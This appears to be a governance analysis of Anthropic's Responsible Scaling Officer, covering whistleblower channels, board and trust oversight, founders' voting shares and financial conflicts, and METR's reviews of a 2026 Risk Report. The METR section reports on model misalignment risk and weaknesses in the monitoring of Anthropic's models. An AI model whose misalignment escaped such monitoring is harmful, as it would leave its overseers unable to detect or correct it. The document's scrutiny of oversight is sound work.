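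The trustees have a similar limitation. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees and an empty fifth seat: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees can compensate by requesting an outside review of a Risk Report, if they recognize when they need one.

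### How staff report a violation

Suppose an engineer discovers that Anthropic has stopped running a safeguard it described in its last Risk Report. The engineer could ask about it on the company's internal chat, which an Anthropic employee described in 2024 as the usual way to raise such concerns. Under version 3.4, staff can also make a formal report, either by name or anonymously, and choose who receives it. The choices must include the Officer and at least one executive who does not report to the Officer.

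The same employee explained how the anonymous channel worked in 2024. It ran on an outside company's website, which staff could reach from a personal device or after leaving Anthropic. They could upload documents, and they got a random password that let them return to answer questions without identifying themselves. The employee acknowledged that this cannot protect someone who is the only person who could know about a problem. That person has to rely on Anthropic's promise not to retaliate.

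Anthropic must promptly investigate each report, correct any violation and record its findings. The quarterly update to the Board covers all reports, including those Anthropic did not substantiate. Without that rule, the Officer could keep a complaint from the Board by deciding it was unfounded. If Anthropic confirms a violation that poses a material safety risk, it must tell the Board promptly and may also tell the public.

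The policy does not specify who investigates these reports, but the Officer's duties include both "receiving and addressing" them and interpreting the policy. An employee who believes a model has crossed a threshold may therefore be complaining to the person who decided it had not. The employee could report to the other executive instead, but that executive might well defer to the Officer on what the policy means.

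Anthropic published its detailed rules for these reports in December 2025. AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, welcomed this in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). OpenAI was the only other major AI company to have done the same, and it had acted after a scandal. AIWI objected that the document covered only violations of the RSP and left other misconduct to unpublished rules. AIWI also wanted regular figures on how many reports staff make, how many are anonymous and how often those who report face retaliation. Anthropic had informally shared some information about usage in an earlier review of the policy with METR.

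AIWI noted that in 95% of the retaliation cases that the US Securities and Exchange Commission documented, the whistleblower had first reported the problem internally. Most whistleblowers report internally first, including 75% of those in successful cases in 2021, so the 95% figure is less alarming than it sounds. Still, it shows why a promise not to retaliate is hard to trust without figures.

Staff also have some protection that does not depend on the Officer. Version 3.4 bars Anthropic from using non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. At least 200 employees must also receive the unredacted Risk Report, so they can compare it with what they see at work.

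### Complaints about the Officer

Anthropic has had a separate route for complaints about the Officer since at least 2024, but for much of that time it led to another co-founder.

| Arrangement | Ordinary reports go to | Reports about the Officer go to |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, as an employee described it | The Officer, by default | The Board, with Daniela Amodei as the person responsible |
| Rules published in December 2025 | The Officer | The president, who is Daniela Amodei |
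| Update published in March 2026 | More channels than before, plus a way to make informal inquiries | No separate change announced |
| Version 3.4, July 2026 | A choice that includes the Officer and an executive who does not report to the Officer | At least one member of the Board |

Daniela Amodei is Anthropic's president, a co-founder and the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. When the employee described the 2024 arrangement on an online forum, another user asked for a director other than the Amodeis, in case a concern involved the chief executive. The employee saw the problem and offered to suggest the change. Complaints about Kaplan still went to Daniela Amodei in December 2025, when AIWI identified him as the Officer.

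The requirement for a Board member probably dates from version 3.0, since Anthropic's notes on later changes do not mention it. It improves on the 2025 rules less than it seems. Daniela Amodei now chairs the Board, so Anthropic could satisfy the requirement by keeping her as the recipient. It could also name Dario Amodei, a director who decides on Risk Reports jointly with the Officer. Anthropic could fix this problem by naming someone like Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder and the Board's lead independent director. The policy also does not explicitly keep the Officer out of an investigation into their own conduct.

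It is also unclear what counts as a complaint about the Officer. If an employee thinks that Anthropic released a model with inadequate safeguards, the complaint is about the company, but the Officer presumably approved the release. Many of the most serious complaints would be like this, and the requirement to involve a Board member will not apply to them unless Anthropic treats them as complaints about the Officer.

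Forum users in 2024 also doubted that any director was independent enough to hear a complaint about the Amodeis. One argued that people should assume a chief executive has effectively chosen the board unless there is evidence otherwise. That concern is weaker now that the Trust elects a majority of the board, but it still applies if the complaint goes to a director who is also a founder.

### The founders' shares and votes

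*Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) lists Kaplan and McCandlish among the seven members of the founders' company, along with Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark and Christopher Olah. A single special share gives that company 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) kept those terms and scheduled the share's issue for just before the public offering closed.

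Lichtenberg explains that a majority of the founders decides how to use these votes. An Officer who is one of the seven founders therefore cannot control the result alone. If the founders cannot form a majority, the votes split in the same proportions as those of the public shareholders. The special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the company for 90 days.

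Kaplan helps choose some of the directors who oversee him. Those directors are a minority, and the Trust can remove the directors it elects, so the founders cannot simply take over the Board. But Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The strongest outside check on the Officer therefore depends partly on a group that includes him choosing not to use that power.

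The founders' financial stake may matter as much as the votes. According to Lichtenberg, each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Anthropic (2026) priced its public offering on November 18 at $83 a share, which makes each founder's holding worth about $20 billion. If delaying a model lowered the share price by 1%, each founder would lose about $200 million on paper. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but each would still lose about $40 million on the remaining 20%.

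Even an honest Officer with a stake that large has a reason to give the company the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is unclear, as it often is. A catastrophe caused by Claude would presumably destroy much of the stake's value, but shareholders would bear only part of the harm, while they receive much of the gain from an early release.

Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers of Risk Reports and their superiors from having a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there. It sets no conflict-of-interest standard for the Officer. Applying the same standard would not be sensible, because few employees would meet it, but the policy could require the Officer to disclose conflicts or give up some decisions.

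### Should the Officer be a senior insider?

Risk managers often divide responsibility into "three lines of defense", a model the researcher Jonas Schuett has applied to AI companies. The people who build and run a product manage its risks from day to day. A separate risk or compliance team sets standards and challenges the first group. Internal auditors check both groups and report to the board. The separation is useful because people tend to judge their own work poorly, especially when they want it to succeed.

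As Chief Science Officer, Kaplan belongs with the people who build Anthropic's models, but as Responsible Scaling Officer he also approves the risk assessments of those models. He oversees how the company implements the policy and receives reports of violations. The policy's closest equivalent to an independent audit is an annual outside review, which does not assess the quality of his decisions.

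The first argument for appointing someone like Kaplan is his authority. The Officer may have to tell a research team to wait, or take staff from a product that customers want. A compliance manager several levels down might try to do this and be overruled. A co-founder can take the dispute directly to the chief executive, and does not need the salary. In that respect, Kaplan is probably more independent of Dario Amodei than a hired Officer would be, even though he has a larger stake in the company's success.

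Technical knowledge and access also matter. Judging whether a model is dangerous often requires knowing how staff trained and tested it, and an outsider may not know what to ask. Anthropic also keeps some of the relevant evidence secret to avoid helping competitors. An Officer who relied on summaries could miss a flaw that a scientist inside the company would spot.

These are good reasons to want an experienced Officer with high rank and full access, but not reasons for the Officer to hold another senior job or a founder's stake. Anthropic could appoint a full-time Officer with the same access and let only the Board dismiss them. Such a person might have less informal influence than a co-founder, but would not have to judge models made by their own research colleagues. They would also depend less on the chief executive, a dependence that a co-founder can avoid only through personal wealth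 and standing.

Most of the outside criticism described so far is about Anthropic more broadly. AIWI did not question the Officer's independence in its first reaction to the reporting rules. Williams and Freund criticized the content of version 3.0, and Mowshowitz criticized the company's overall governance. The forum users came closest to criticizing the Officer's post, but they were mostly concerned with who would hear complaints about the company's leaders.

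### METR's reviews of an approved assessment

If the Officer's position impaired their judgment, it might show in the quality of the assessments they approve. METR reviewed two chapters of one such assessment, the August 2026 Risk Report.

The first review, in October, covered misaligned models. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had less confidence in the company's training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted its methods would detect a higher risk. Internal examples left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from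 outside.

So the conclusion may have been right even though the argument for it was poor. That is a serious weakness because Anthropic will use the same process on more capable models. If limited ability keeps the risk low, that protection will fade as models improve, and the methods METR doubted may not detect its loss.

For its November review of the chapter on automated research, METR had much more access, including to extensive non-public data. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, though it thought they might already have crossed the AI research threshold. METR's wider *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the review, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that AI's help with research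 probably explained most of the speedup.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was able to disclose this, and also said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organizations were uncertain how to combine it.

Under the policy, the chief executive and the Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, so METR's October criticism applies to their judgment as well as to the staff who wrote the report. The chief executive and the Officer could reply that an assessment can be adequate for calling a risk "low" without confidently ruling out misalignment. Because the policy does not define "adequate", it is hard either to fault their decision or to trust it.

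The Officer's lack of independence is harder to blame. If the models had crossed the AI research threshold by July, someone with a stake in the company might have been slow to notice, because acknowledging the crossing can bring extra scrutiny. But an Officer with no shares and no other job might have reached the same conclusion from such ambiguous evidence. The Board and the Trust can judge better than METR whether the lack of independence mattered, because the policy entitles them to the internal feedback on each Risk Report. They can check whether colleagues raised the same objections before the Officer approved the report.
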